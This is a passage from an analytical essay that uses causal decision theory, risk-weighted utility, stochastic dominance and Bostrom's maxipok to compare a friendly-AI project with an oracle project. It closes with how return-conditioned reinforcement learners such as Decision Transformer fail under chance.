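attempt an oracle: 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.29

The same sum for the other two outcomes completes the distributions:

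| Action | Good | Flawed | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt a friendly AI | 0.205 | 0.2575 | 0.5375 |
| Attempt an oracle | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Attempting the oracle is the better action, even though a completed friendly AI has a higher chance of a good future than a completed oracle and a quarter of the chance of a catastrophe. Most of the chance of a good future from attempting friendly AI, 0.15 out of 0.205, comes from cases where the team gives up and things go well anyway.

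If a good future is worth 1, a flawed one 0.5 and a catastrophe 0, each ending has an expected utility of its own: 0.925 for a completed friendly AI, 0.65 for a completed oracle, 0.35 for abandonment and 0.125 for false completion. Weighting these by the chances of the endings gives

attempt a friendly AI: 0.05 × 0.925 + 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.125 ≈ 0.334

attempt an oracle: 0.40 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.125 = 0.425

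With only two possible outcomes, the agent wouldn't need their values. It could take the action most likely to cause the better one, as Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018) point out in *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems*. Here the agent has to say how bad a flawed future is, or use a ranking rule that works with less exact values.

The list of actions should also include doing nothing. If doing nothing leaves the world as an abandoned project would, it scores 0.35, which is more than the friendly attempt. Compared with abandonment, a completed friendly AI gains 0.575 with probability 0.05, an expected gain of about 0.029, while a false completion loses 0.225 with probability 0.20, an expected loss of 0.045. Someone who compared only the two projects would correctly prefer the oracle, but wouldn't notice that the friendly attempt does more harm than good on these figures.

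### How likely completion has to be

The friendly project scores badly mainly because it has only a 5 per cent chance of completion. Call that chance c, and suppose that any increase in it comes out of the chance of abandonment, so that false completion stays at 0.20. Then

EU(attempt a friendly AI) = 0.925c + 0.35 × (0.80 − c) + 0.125 × 0.20 = 0.305 + 0.575c

This equals the oracle's 0.425 when c is 0.12/0.575, or about 0.21. Attempting the friendly AI is better than attempting the oracle when c is above about 21 per cent, and better than doing nothing when c is above about 8 per cent.

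Two people can therefore agree about every figure in the second table and still recommend different projects, because one puts the probability of friendly completion, c, at 5 per cent and the other at 25. Armstrong and the Singularity Institute had a similar disagreement in 2012, or at least Armstrong thought they did. They can calculate the break-even value of c to see how exact their estimates need to be. If both put c between 2 and 15 per cent, they can choose between the two projects without agreeing on a more exact figure, though they might have to agree on one before choosing between the friendly project and nothing.

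The 21 per cent break-even also depends on which outcomes the extra completions replace. If a team became more likely to finish because it got better at spotting its own mistakes, some of the extra completions would replace false completions, which are worse than abandonment. If all of them did, the break-even would fall to about 16 per cent.

### Supporting a project that others have started

A small supporter usually doesn't decide whether a project exists. Both projects may go ahead whatever the supporter does, and a donation only shifts the chances a little. Suppose that it moves one percentage point of probability from abandonment to completion:

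friendly AI project: 0.01 × (0.925 − 0.35) = 0.00575

oracle project: 0.01 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.0030

The same shift is worth nearly twice as much in the friendly project. If a donation would raise either project's chance of completion by one percentage point, the donor should support the friendly AI, even though a founder choosing which project to start should choose the oracle. The founder has to consider the whole distribution of outcomes, including the 75 per cent chance of abandonment. The donor can't change most of that distribution, and needs to know only how much better completion is than abandonment and how much the donation would change the chances of each.

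A donation may well not raise both projects' chances of completion by the same number of percentage points. If it raised each chance by a tenth of its present value, the friendly project would go from 5 to 5.5 per cent and the oracle from 40 to 44 per cent. The gains would then be about 0.003 and 0.012, making the oracle four times as good a use of the money. With these values, the friendly project is the better one to support if the donation would raise its chance of completion by at least 0.52 times as many points as it would raise the oracle's.

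Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares efforts to prevent an AI takeover in a similar way. Forethought asks whether people should focus on scenarios where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 or by 2035. It separates the probability of a scenario from "leverage", the impact somebody can have if the scenario is real. Forethought roughly estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario. Somebody who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in that scenario would therefore have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could manage this, since skilled people would be scarce if time were short. Funders probably couldn't, because new projects take time to absorb large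 sums. The best project to support can therefore depend on whether the supporter offers money or expertise.

The donor also needs to estimate which outcomes would become more likely if abandonment became less likely. Money that only keeps a team working reduces the chance of abandonment, but it also gives the team more chances to finish the wrong thing. Suppose the cases where the money prevents abandonment split between completion and false completion in the same ratio as the project's other unabandoned cases, which is one to four for the friendly AI and two to one for the oracle.

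| One point of probability moved | Friendly AI project | Oracle project |
|---|---|---|
| From abandonment to completion | +0.00575 | +0.0030 |
| From false completion to completion | +0.0080 | +0.00525 |
| From false completion to abandonment | +0.00225 | +0.00225 |
| From abandonment to the project's usual mix of the other two | −0.00065 | +0.00125 |

On these figures, funding the friendly team's general running costs does slight harm. The most beneficial entry is funding something that makes its completed design more likely to be right. Funding an outside check that leads a mistaken team to stop helps both projects equally. If it caught half of the friendly team's false completions, it would add 0.0225, as much as raising the chance of completion by nearly four points.

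This assumes that a completion brought about by the donor's money would be as good as the others. The 0.90 describes friendly AI projects that complete without the donation, and those may be the ones with careful staff and plenty of time. A project that finishes only because of a late donation may be in worse shape. That would affect the value of changing the ending, but not the averages for the two attempts. Conditioning on the ending is correct for those averages because the team's carefulness is part of how the project came to end that way. The friendly project keeps its advantage over the oracle, point for point, as long as its extra completions are worth more than the oracle's.

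### Cases where the choice makes no difference

Somebody who thinks the world is probably doomed may feel that the calculation is pointless, since every action ends badly most of the time. But the ranking depends only on differences. Let w stand for a way the world might be that the agent's choice can't affect, such as how hard it is to make a powerful AI safe. Then

EU(a) − EU(b) = Σ P(w) × [EU(a in w) − EU(b in w)]

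If a and b do equally well in some world, the bracket is zero and that world doesn't affect the comparison, however probable it is. In this invented example, an agent can put its effort into one bold scheme or into groundwork that would be useful in many situations. The last two columns give the chance of survival.

| World | Probability | Bold scheme | Groundwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing would help | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
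| The scheme is sound | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| An unexpected opportunity appears | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The scheme gives an overall chance of 0.036 and the groundwork 0.056. The first row contributes nothing to either. An agent who crossed it out and rescaled the other two probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 would get 0.18 and 0.28, and would make the same choice. Crossing out a row in which everybody survived whatever the agent did would also leave the choice unchanged.

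We can't leave out a project's endings in this way, because their probabilities depend on the action. In the example of the two attempts, abandonment is worth 0.35 for either project, but its probability is 75 per cent for the friendly attempt and 40 per cent for the oracle. Leaving it out would remove 0.2625 from the friendly attempt's score and only 0.14 from the oracle's.

Some writers conclude that people should concentrate on worlds of middling difficulty, which *Different senses of alignment by default* calls "affectable worlds". The post describes five views of how hard alignment is, from guaranteed to nearly impossible, where alignment means that an AI's goals are what people intended. In the fourth, "tractable alignment", a special effort is needed and would probably succeed. The post gives this view a probability of a little under 50 per cent but argues that it may still dominate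 the calculation, because effort is mostly unnecessary in the easier worlds and mostly futile in the hardest one. Holden Karnofsky reaches a similar position in *Success without dignity*. He thinks that people could be doomed even if safety work goes as well as they could reasonably hope, and could be fine even if it goes very badly, but that many outcomes are open, which is when extra effort is most valuable.

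If an effort multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same amount in every world, it raises the chance of success most in worlds where that chance is near 50 per cent. Raising the odds by a tenth takes a 50 per cent chance to 52.4 per cent, but a 1 per cent chance only to 1.1 and a 99 per cent chance to 99.1. The gain at 50 per cent is more than twenty times as large as at either extreme. But efforts may not work like this. A treaty that halted AI development, for example, might do most of its good in the worlds where success is otherwise least likely.

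The formula in *Different senses of alignment by default* multiplies the probability of a world by the value of an intervention there and by its tractability. Applied to one world at a time, it omits the intervention's effects in the other worlds. The post's author also suspects that policies designed for the nearly impossible case could backfire in the tractable one. Summing over all worlds includes such harm, as long as the agent crosses out only the rows where the difference is zero.

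### Assuming that the plan will work

People who ignore worlds where the choice makes no difference can easily start ignoring every world where the plan fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against this in his 2022 post "Death with Dignity", where he argued that humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI and should at least try to improve its odds. He imagined someone defending a clever scheme by saying that if it can't work, everyone is dead anyway, so all the expected utility lies in the worlds where it does.

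In the table above, this person would look only at the second row, where the scheme beats groundwork by 0.9 to 0.1. But the third row is nine times as likely, and there the scheme lowers the chance of survival by using up people and money. Yudkowsky thought that surviving worlds would mostly look like the third row. He expected people in those worlds to keep working within a bad situation until something turned out better than expected, and to be ready to use it.

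He also pointed out that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 30 per cent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of about 0.2 per cent. He thought that such plans usually do active harm, because the people who devise them dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise.

Yudkowsky's third complaint was that schemes in an untested field work less often than they seem likely to. He guessed that a scheme that looked certain to work, even to him, might have a 50 per cent chance in practice, and that one that looked 40 per cent likely to work had no chance. He had no data for these figures and they may be too pessimistic, but research on the planning fallacy also finds that people are too optimistic about their plans. In the running example, correcting for this would lower the chance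 of completion. Some of the probability removed should probably go to false completion, because a team that is too confident in its design is also likely to be too confident that it has built it.

Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, defended planning for the cases that people can still win. "Play to your outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a player who is far behind works out which cards could still rescue the game and plays so as to win if one of them turns up. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a less depressing name, and he agreed that nobody should assume a particular unlikely scheme will work. In real life, he added, people may have to spend most of their time looking for ways to win, because they don't start with a list of them.

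The card player's reasoning is valid because every loss counts the same. If the rescuing card doesn't come, it makes no difference how the player used the last few turns, so those cases drop out. Failed AI projects aren't all equal in this way. Abandonment is worth 0.35 in the running example and false completion 0.125, and an agent who treats both as "lost anyway" will take risks that turn the first into the second. An agent who assumes completion will compare 0.925 with 0.65 and attempt the friendly AI, which is the mistake of treating do(complete FAI) as an option. (A machine can make this mistake too, if its designers have it choose actions by assuming that it succeeds.)

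Ladish distinguished "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right in any successful plan. He thought it was legitimate to work on one of the latter even if the rest of the plan probably wouldn't come together in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that survival by some route requires a sound theory, a slowdown by rivals and a reliable way to inspect them, with independent chances of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The route then has a 1 per cent chance of working. One research programme would raise the chance of a sound theory to 0.4, adding 1 percentage point to the chance of survival, and another would raise it to 0.3, adding half a point. The first adds twice as much however likely the other two conditions are, because their combined probability, here 0.05, multiplies both gains. A researcher choosing between these programmes can therefore work as though the slowdown and the inspections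 will happen.

The shortcut fails if either programme has effects outside the route. If the first programme's publications helped careless rivals, and so lowered the chance of survival through other routes by 0.6 points, its net gain would be 0.4 points, less than the second programme's 0.5. Someone who took the slowdown and inspections for granted would estimate the first programme's gain at 20 points, and the 0.6-point loss would seem too small to matter.

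### Averaging over rival causal models

So far the agent has used one causal graph and one set of probabilities. In practice, informed people disagree about what causes what. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2019), in *Causal Games and Causal Nash Equilibrium*, consider an agent who knows that its actions have effects but doesn't know which causal model is the true one. Building on Savage's theorem about rational preferences, they conclude that a rational agent chooses as if it gave each model a probability and averaged the effects of each action over the models. Where g stands for a model,

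P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(g) × P_g(o | do(a))

The agent calculates each P_g(o | do(a)) using the decomposition by endings, with model g's figures. The weight P(g) is the agent's current confidence in g. As in Lewis's version of causal decision theory, this weight is the same whichever action the agent is considering.

Wei Dai's view that an oracle is a short step from a dangerous agent can serve as a rival model. Suppose that, if he is right, a completed oracle leads to a good future with probability 0.20, a flawed one with 0.20 and a catastrophe with 0.60, and everything else stays the same. The friendly attempt still scores 0.334. The oracle attempt scores

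0.40 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.125 = 0.285

An agent who gives Dai's model a 60 per cent chance and the original model 40 per cent gets

attempt an oracle: 0.6 × 0.285 + 0.4 × 0.425 = 0.341

which is still slightly more than the friendly attempt, although less than doing nothing. If the agent had to start one of the two projects, picking the likelier model and ignoring the other would lead it to choose the friendly AI. The average favours the oracle because the oracle gains more if Dai is wrong than it loses if he is right. The two attempts break even when Dai's model has a probability of about 65 per cent.

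The agent can revise these weights as evidence comes in. Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues describe a simulation in which an artificial doctor was told which variables affected which, but not how strongly. It chose treatments using its current beliefs and updated those beliefs after each result. Over 200 rounds, it earned about as much reward as Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method.

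Studying how quickly people have adapted earlier AI systems for other uses might provide some evidence about Dai's model, which nobody can test by releasing 200 oracles. If the agent could learn for certain which model was right before choosing between the two attempts, it would attempt the oracle in the 40 per cent of cases where Dai was wrong and the friendly AI in the rest, for an expected value of 0.370. The information would be worth about 0.029, as much as a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of completing the friendly AI. If the agent could also choose to do nothing, it would do so when it learned that Dai was right, for an expected value of 0.380. Without the information it would do nothing and get 0.350, so the information would be worth slightly more in this case, 0.030.

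## Ranking the distributions

Dawid lets the agent rank outcome distributions by whatever features matter to it. The distributions already calculated for the two attempts are easy to rank because the oracle attempt is better at every level. This table shows the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome:

| Chance of | Attempt a friendly AI | Attempt an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| A flawed future or better | 0.4625 | 0.56 |
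| A good future | 0.205 | 0.29 |

The oracle attempt has a lower chance of catastrophe (0.44 against 0.5375) and a lower chance of either a catastrophe or a flawed future (0.71 against 0.795).

### Stochastic dominance

One distribution first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) compares a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads with one that pays $2 if it lands tails. The heads ticket is better if the coin lands heads, but the tails ticket dominates because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a higher chance of winning $2.

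Dominance settles the choice for everyone who maximises expected utility and agrees that good is better than flawed and flawed better than catastrophic. *Buchak on risk and rationality*, a 2014 post on a blog about mathematical philosophy, rewrites expected utility in a form that makes this easy to see. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that far:

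EU = U(catastrophe) + P(flawed or better) × [U(flawed) − U(catastrophe)] + P(good) × [U(good) − U(flawed)]

The oracle attempt's lead is therefore

0.0975 × [U(flawed) − U(catastrophe)] + 0.085 × [U(good) − U(flawed)]

Both brackets are positive for anyone who orders the outcomes this way, so the lead is positive too. The lead is about 0.091 with the earlier values of 0, 0.5 and 1, but the ordering alone is enough to choose.

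The oracle attempt also dominates doing nothing, which has a 0.50 chance of a flawed future or better and a 0.20 chance of a good one. Neither doing nothing nor the friendly attempt dominates the other, since the friendly attempt has a slightly higher chance of a good future (0.205). In such cases, as Tarsney notes, utility functions that rank the outcomes in the same order can disagree about which option is better. Here doing nothing is better if a flawed future is worth more than about 0.12, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and a good future is 1.

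### An outcome worse than extinction

The list in the 2012 exchange included a lifeless universe and eternal torture, and "catastrophe" covers both. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probability of something worse than extinction is 0.01 after the friendly attempt and 0.03 after the oracle attempt. The rest of the probability of catastrophe after each attempt is the probability of extinction.

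| Outcome | Attempt a friendly AI | Attempt an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.205 | 0.29 |
| Flawed | 0.2575 | 0.27 |
| Extinction | 0.5275 | 0.41 |
| Worse than extinction | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The oracle attempt no longer dominates, because the friendly attempt has the higher chance of extinction or better, 0.99 against 0.97. The agent now has to say how bad the worst outcome is. Keep extinction at 0, a flawed future at 0.5 and a good one at 1, and call the value of the worst outcome w:

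attempt a friendly AI: 0.205 × 1 + 0.2575 × 0.5 + 0.01w = 0.33375 + 0.01w

attempt an oracle: 0.29 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.03w = 0.425 + 0.03w

The two are equal when 0.02w = −0.09125, so w is about −4.6. Below that, the friendly attempt has the higher expected utility.

Someone who maximises expected utility can find out whether they value the worst outcome above or below −4.6 by imagining a choice between certain extinction and a gamble between the good future and the worst outcome. If they value the worst outcome at −4.6, they would accept the gamble when its chance of the worst outcome was below about 18 per cent. Someone who would refuse the gamble at 10 per cent should prefer the friendly attempt to the oracle attempt.

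If doing nothing also carries a 0.01 chance of the worst outcome, it scores 0.35 + 0.01w, which beats the friendly attempt for every w and the oracle attempt when w is below −3.75. The comparisons below therefore assume the agent has to start one of the two projects.

### Expected utility and tiny probabilities

The usual case for expected utility rests on axioms, which are general conditions on reasonable choice. One of them, the sure-thing principle, concerns an event that the agent can't influence. If the agent ought to choose A supposing the event happens, and also supposing it doesn't, then it ought to choose A. An agent whose choices satisfy all the axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

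The main objection is that very small probabilities can decide the ranking. In the example, the chances of the worst outcome differ by two percentage points. If they differed by only one in a million, the friendly attempt would still rank higher for any w below −91,250. Hardly any evidence about AI projects is precise enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero, and anyone can make w that low by imagining a terrible enough outcome.

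The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses two ways to keep tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes from dominating a decision. The agent could ignore probabilities below some threshold, but then the result depends on how finely it divides the outcomes. Ten kinds of eternal torture might each have a probability below the threshold even though their combined probability is above it. The agent could instead put a limit on utility, but then it would take extreme risks when utility is already near the lower limit, since the outcome could hardly get worse.

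The encyclopedia also gives an argument for letting tiny probabilities count. Suppose you can either benefit one person for certain, picked at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way, but would get more from the gamble. The gamble is therefore better for each person, and it is hard to say why you should refuse it, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

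### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that a rational agent may also give extra weight to the worse possibilities. Her rule uses the same sum of improvements but passes each probability through a risk function, r, that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. With the outcomes numbered from worst to best,

REU = U₁ + Σ r(P(outcome j or better)) × (Uⱼ − Uⱼ₋₁)

where the sum starts from the second-worst outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which shrinks the chance of each improvement. That function gives the score an intuitive meaning: it is the average result if the agent drew twice from the distribution and had to keep the worse draw.

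With r(p) = p², the two attempts score

attempt a friendly AI: w + 0.99² × (0 − w) + 0.4625² × 0.5 + 0.205² × 0.5 ≈ 0.128 + 0.020w

attempt an oracle: w + 0.97² × (0 − w) + 0.56² × 0.5 + 0.29² × 0.5 ≈ 0.199 + 0.059w

The friendly attempt is now better if w is below about −1.8, whereas under expected utility w had to be below −4.6. Two people who agree on every probability and both set w at −3 could still choose different projects because one is more cautious. In the version with only three outcomes, both would choose the oracle. Raising the probability of any improvement raises the score, so Buchak's rule never favours a dominated option.

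The best-known evidence for her rule is a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described. The prizes are Bad, OK and Good, and the usual version has these four lotteries:

| Lottery | Bad | OK | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* says that a reasonable person might prefer A to B, for safety, and also prefer D to C. Expected utility theory can't allow both, whatever the utilities, because preferring A to B requires 0.11 × U(OK) to be more than 0.10 × U(Good) + 0.01 × U(Bad), and preferring D to C requires it to be less. The risk function r(p) = p² does allow both. If Bad, OK and Good are worth 0, 1 and 2, A scores 1 against 0.9901 for B, and D scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for C.

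The main objection to Buchak's rule uses the same lotteries. We can arrange them so that A and B both give OK in the same 89 per cent of cases, and C and D both give Bad in those cases. In the other 11 per cent, A is the same as C, and B is the same as D. Someone who chooses A over B but D over C is therefore letting what happens in the 89 per cent affect their choice, even though the choice makes no difference there. This violates the sure-thing principle. It also means that an agent following the rule can't just ignore the worlds where every action does equally well, as an expected-utility maximiser can.

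Another argument against caution comes from considering many decisions together. Suppose a bet wins 2 or loses 1 with equal probability. With r(p) = p² it scores −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so the cautious agent refuses. But a hundred such independent bets, taken as a package, score more than 40, because large losses are so unlikely. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when we consider the larger series a decision belongs to, all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer us to maximise expected value every time. This is persuasive for a foundation that makes hundreds of grants, but less so for an attempt to build a powerful AI, because the stakes would far outweigh everything else in the series and extinction would end it.

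Buchak's theory also leaves the agent to supply r. According to Ahmed's *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is enough for rational preferences, so she allows r(p) = p as well as p². Tiny probabilities can still dominate under her rule if r rises throughout and utility has no limits, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

### Tarsney's background uncertainty

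Tarsney wants a rule that requires no risk function and doesn't make choices depend too heavily on tiny probabilities. He proposes that an option is rationally permissible if and only if no other option stochastically dominates it. This rule is less permissive than it sounds, because he shows that dominance becomes much more common once the agent counts its uncertainty about things its choice doesn't affect. Without that uncertainty, the rule would permit choosing a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives over a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000, because neither option dominates the other.

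His example is a gamble that saves two lives or causes one death, with equal probability. It doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to end at zero or better and the gamble has only a half chance of that. But the result can change if the agent cares about the total value in the world and is very unsure what that total is before it acts. Counting each life as one unit, the gamble can lift the total to x or above if it starts up to two units below x, and can drop it below x if it starts at x or less than one unit above. If all the starting totals in those two ranges are about equally likely, the gamble is about twice as likely to lift the total to x or above as to drop it below x. If this is true for every x, the gamble dominates doing nothing.

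To state the general condition, take every level of value and find how much more likely option A is than option B to reach it. Adding up these differences where A is ahead gives A's upside, and adding them up where B is ahead gives its downside. A dominates if

upside / downside > the largest ratio between the background's densities at any two points no further apart than the options' best and worst payoffs

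where the density measures how thickly the probability lies around a value. The two points can lie anywhere on the background, including its far extremes. A widely spread background changes slowly from point to point, so this ratio is close to 1, and almost any option with a higher expected value will dominate.

In the four-outcome example with w set at −3, the oracle attempt leads by 0.0975 at levels between extinction and a flawed future, and by 0.085 at levels between a flawed future and a good one. It trails by 0.02 at levels between −3 and 0.

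upside = 0.5 × 0.0975 + 0.5 × 0.085 = 0.09125

downside = 3 × 0.02 = 0.06

The ratio is about 1.5, so the oracle attempt dominates if the background density never changes by more than that factor over a distance of 4. This condition is stricter than necessary. If the background has a Laplace distribution, which falls away exponentially on both sides of a central peak, the oracle attempt dominates when the middle half of the background spans at least about 6.8 units.

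One unit here is the whole difference between extinction and a good future. When somebody is deciding whether to save two lives, uncertainty about the rest of the world easily makes the background wide enough. Tarsney also requires the background to be independent of the choice and its results, so the agent can't count its uncertainty about how humanity will fare after the project. The agent would instead need to be very unsure about value elsewhere, perhaps in alien civilisations. A bell-curve background would not be enough at any width, because its density falls faster and faster towards the extremes, about which the agent has very little evidence.

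The proposal does limit the power of small probabilities. In Tarsney's example, the background value follows a Laplace distribution, with a 95 per cent chance of being within 500 lives of the centre. An option has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a probability p of saving two lives. Expected value favours it over doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and dominance requires it if p is above about 0.252. If the option might save 2,000 lives instead, expected value favours it when p is above 0.00025, but dominance requires it only when p is above about 0.003, more than ten times as high. When p is between those two figures, the agent may take the gamble but doesn't have to.

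In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) finds it absurd to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates, and treats dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. The criticism is fair for the AI projects, because Tarsney's view would permit an agent without wide enough background uncertainty to start either one, however carefully it had estimated the probabilities.

### Bostrom's rule and its critics

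Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule needs much less information. The rule is that people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential).

Whether a flawed future counts as OK depends on how drastic the loss is. If it counts, the chance of an OK outcome is 0.56 for the oracle attempt, 0.50 for doing nothing, and 0.4625 for the friendly attempt. If only a good future counts, the chances are 0.29, 0.20, and 0.205. The oracle attempt ranks first either way, while doing nothing ranks second if flawed futures count and falls just below the friendly attempt if they don't.

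Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that Maxipok can recommend harmful actions. In its main example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent less valuable. Maxipok favours the government. But if survival without the government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, creating it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

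Forethought divides an action's effect into two parts. P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the average value of the future if people do avoid it. For an action x and a baseline b, in which the agent wastes its resources, the gain is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

This treats catastrophe as worth zero. In the three-outcome version of the AI example, with flawed futures counted as OK, doing nothing has P = 0.50 and K = 0.70, while the oracle attempt has P = 0.56 and K ≈ 0.759. The attempt gains 0.042 from a better chance of survival and 0.033 from better futures for the survivors. Maxipok leaves out the 0.033, which is nearly half of the gain.

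The rule would be harmless if futures were dichotomous, either extremely good or nearly worthless. There would then be only two kinds of outcome, and the agent would just have to make the better one more likely. Forethought considers three reasons to expect this:

- Any decent civilisation might eventually converge on the best one. But a dictator who controlled the future could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it.
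- Value might have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. But suffering doesn't seem to have a matching lower limit, so the bad futures could still vary enormously.
- The best use of resources might be so much better than the others that nothing else counts. But if several groups divided up space and only some used their share well, the total could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum.

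Defenders can reply that Bostrom never claimed the rule was exact. A comment on *Against Maxipok*, a January 2026 forum thread, quotes him calling it at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", and argues that a heuristic can't be true or false. The commenter thinks Forethought is really arguing against the stronger claim that nearly everyone trying to do good should follow the rule. The rule-of-thumb defence works for someone who has to act without estimating much, but an agent who has already worked out the whole distribution gains nothing by ignoring most of it.

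### What one probability of disaster leaves out

The verdicts in the four-outcome example depend on w, the value of the outcome worse than extinction. Buchak's rule is applied here with r(p) = p², and Tarsney's with a Laplace background:

| Rule | w = −1 | w = −3 | w = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Oracle | Oracle | Friendly AI |
| Buchak | Oracle | Friendly AI | Friendly AI |
| Tarsney | Oracle, if the background's middle half spans over 0.9 units | Oracle, if over 6.8 | Friendly AI, if over 8.5 |
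| Bostrom | Oracle | Oracle | Oracle |

Bostrom's rule gives the same answer whatever the value of w, because it treats extinction and eternal torture as equally not OK. Comparing the projects by their probability of disaster, 0.44 against 0.5375, also gives the same answer whatever the value of w. At w = −10, however, the project with the lower probability of disaster has about half the expected utility of the other, 0.125 against 0.234.

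A single probability also doesn't show differences between the futures that people survive. Suppose a strict global ban on AI research would lower the chance of disaster to 0.40, all of it extinction, but would leave every surviving future flawed (these figures are also invented). The ban's expected utility would be 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30. The oracle attempt has a higher expected utility in the three-outcome version, 0.425, although it is more likely to end in disaster.

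How far into the future we count outcomes also matters. A forum *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad explains why reducing a risk can be less valuable when the risk is high. Suppose that every century carries the same chance of extinction and every century people survive is worth 1. If that chance is 20 per cent, people who survive this century will survive 5 centuries on average, including this one. If it is 1 per cent, the average is 100. Cutting only this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.05 in the more dangerous world and 1 in the safer one.

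An agent can keep most of this information by reporting the chance of reaching each level. Four outcomes require three numbers per project: 0.99, 0.4625 and 0.205 for the friendly attempt, and 0.97, 0.56 and 0.29 for the oracle. The oracle attempt is ahead except on the chance of avoiding something worse than extinction. Readers can then ask how reliable the estimated chances of that outcome are (0.01 for the friendly attempt and 0.03 for the oracle), and how much worse than extinction it would be.

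## Building the comparison into an artificial agent

An artificial agent that chooses its own actions needs some way to compare them by the outcomes they would cause. Several designs that work well in games and simulated robots leave out part of this comparison, and the agent then acts as though it could choose the outcome.

### Asking for a high return

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect reward, a number its designers assign to what happens. The return is the total reward from one attempt at a task. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of earlier attempts and can't try actions itself.

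*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a prediction problem. The system learns to predict the next action in the record, given the situation and the return that the attempt went on to earn. A user then enters a high return, and the system outputs the action that would probably go with it. This simple method matched or beat leading offline methods on Atari games and simulated control tasks.

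It has trouble with chance. In this invented example, a risky action pays 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, while a safe action always pays 6. The record contains 50 attempts at each:

| Return | Risky attempts | Safe attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 | 40 | 0 |

All ten attempts that earned 10 used the risky action. If somebody asks for a return of 10, the system therefore takes the risky action every time and earns 2 on average, when it could have had 6. It has calculated

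P(risky | return of 10) = 10/10 = 1

but the decision depends on

P(return of 10 | do(risky)) = 10/50 = 0.2

There is no confounder here, and P(return of 10 | risky) is also 0.2. The mistake is to condition on the result, which removes the 40 failures from the calculation. People who assume that their plan will work make the same mistake. A longer record wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same.

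Asking for a return of 6 would produce the safe action, but the user would have to know beforehand that 6 is the most the system can reliably get. Even a modest target can fail if a gamble sometimes reaches it too.

### Experiments with luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a small gambling task to show this. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The record contains equal numbers of each, along with a third action that is also a losing gamble. Two thirds of the attempts that earned exactly 1 used the sure action, and one third used the gamble. A system asked for 1 copies those proportions and averages

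2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

They also tested two games. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20 per cent chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and some of the recorded games came from a player who always used that column. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, the agent earned 1 for making a tile worth 128. The table shows the best average score for three methods, where 1 is the highest possible:

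| Task | Asking for a return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

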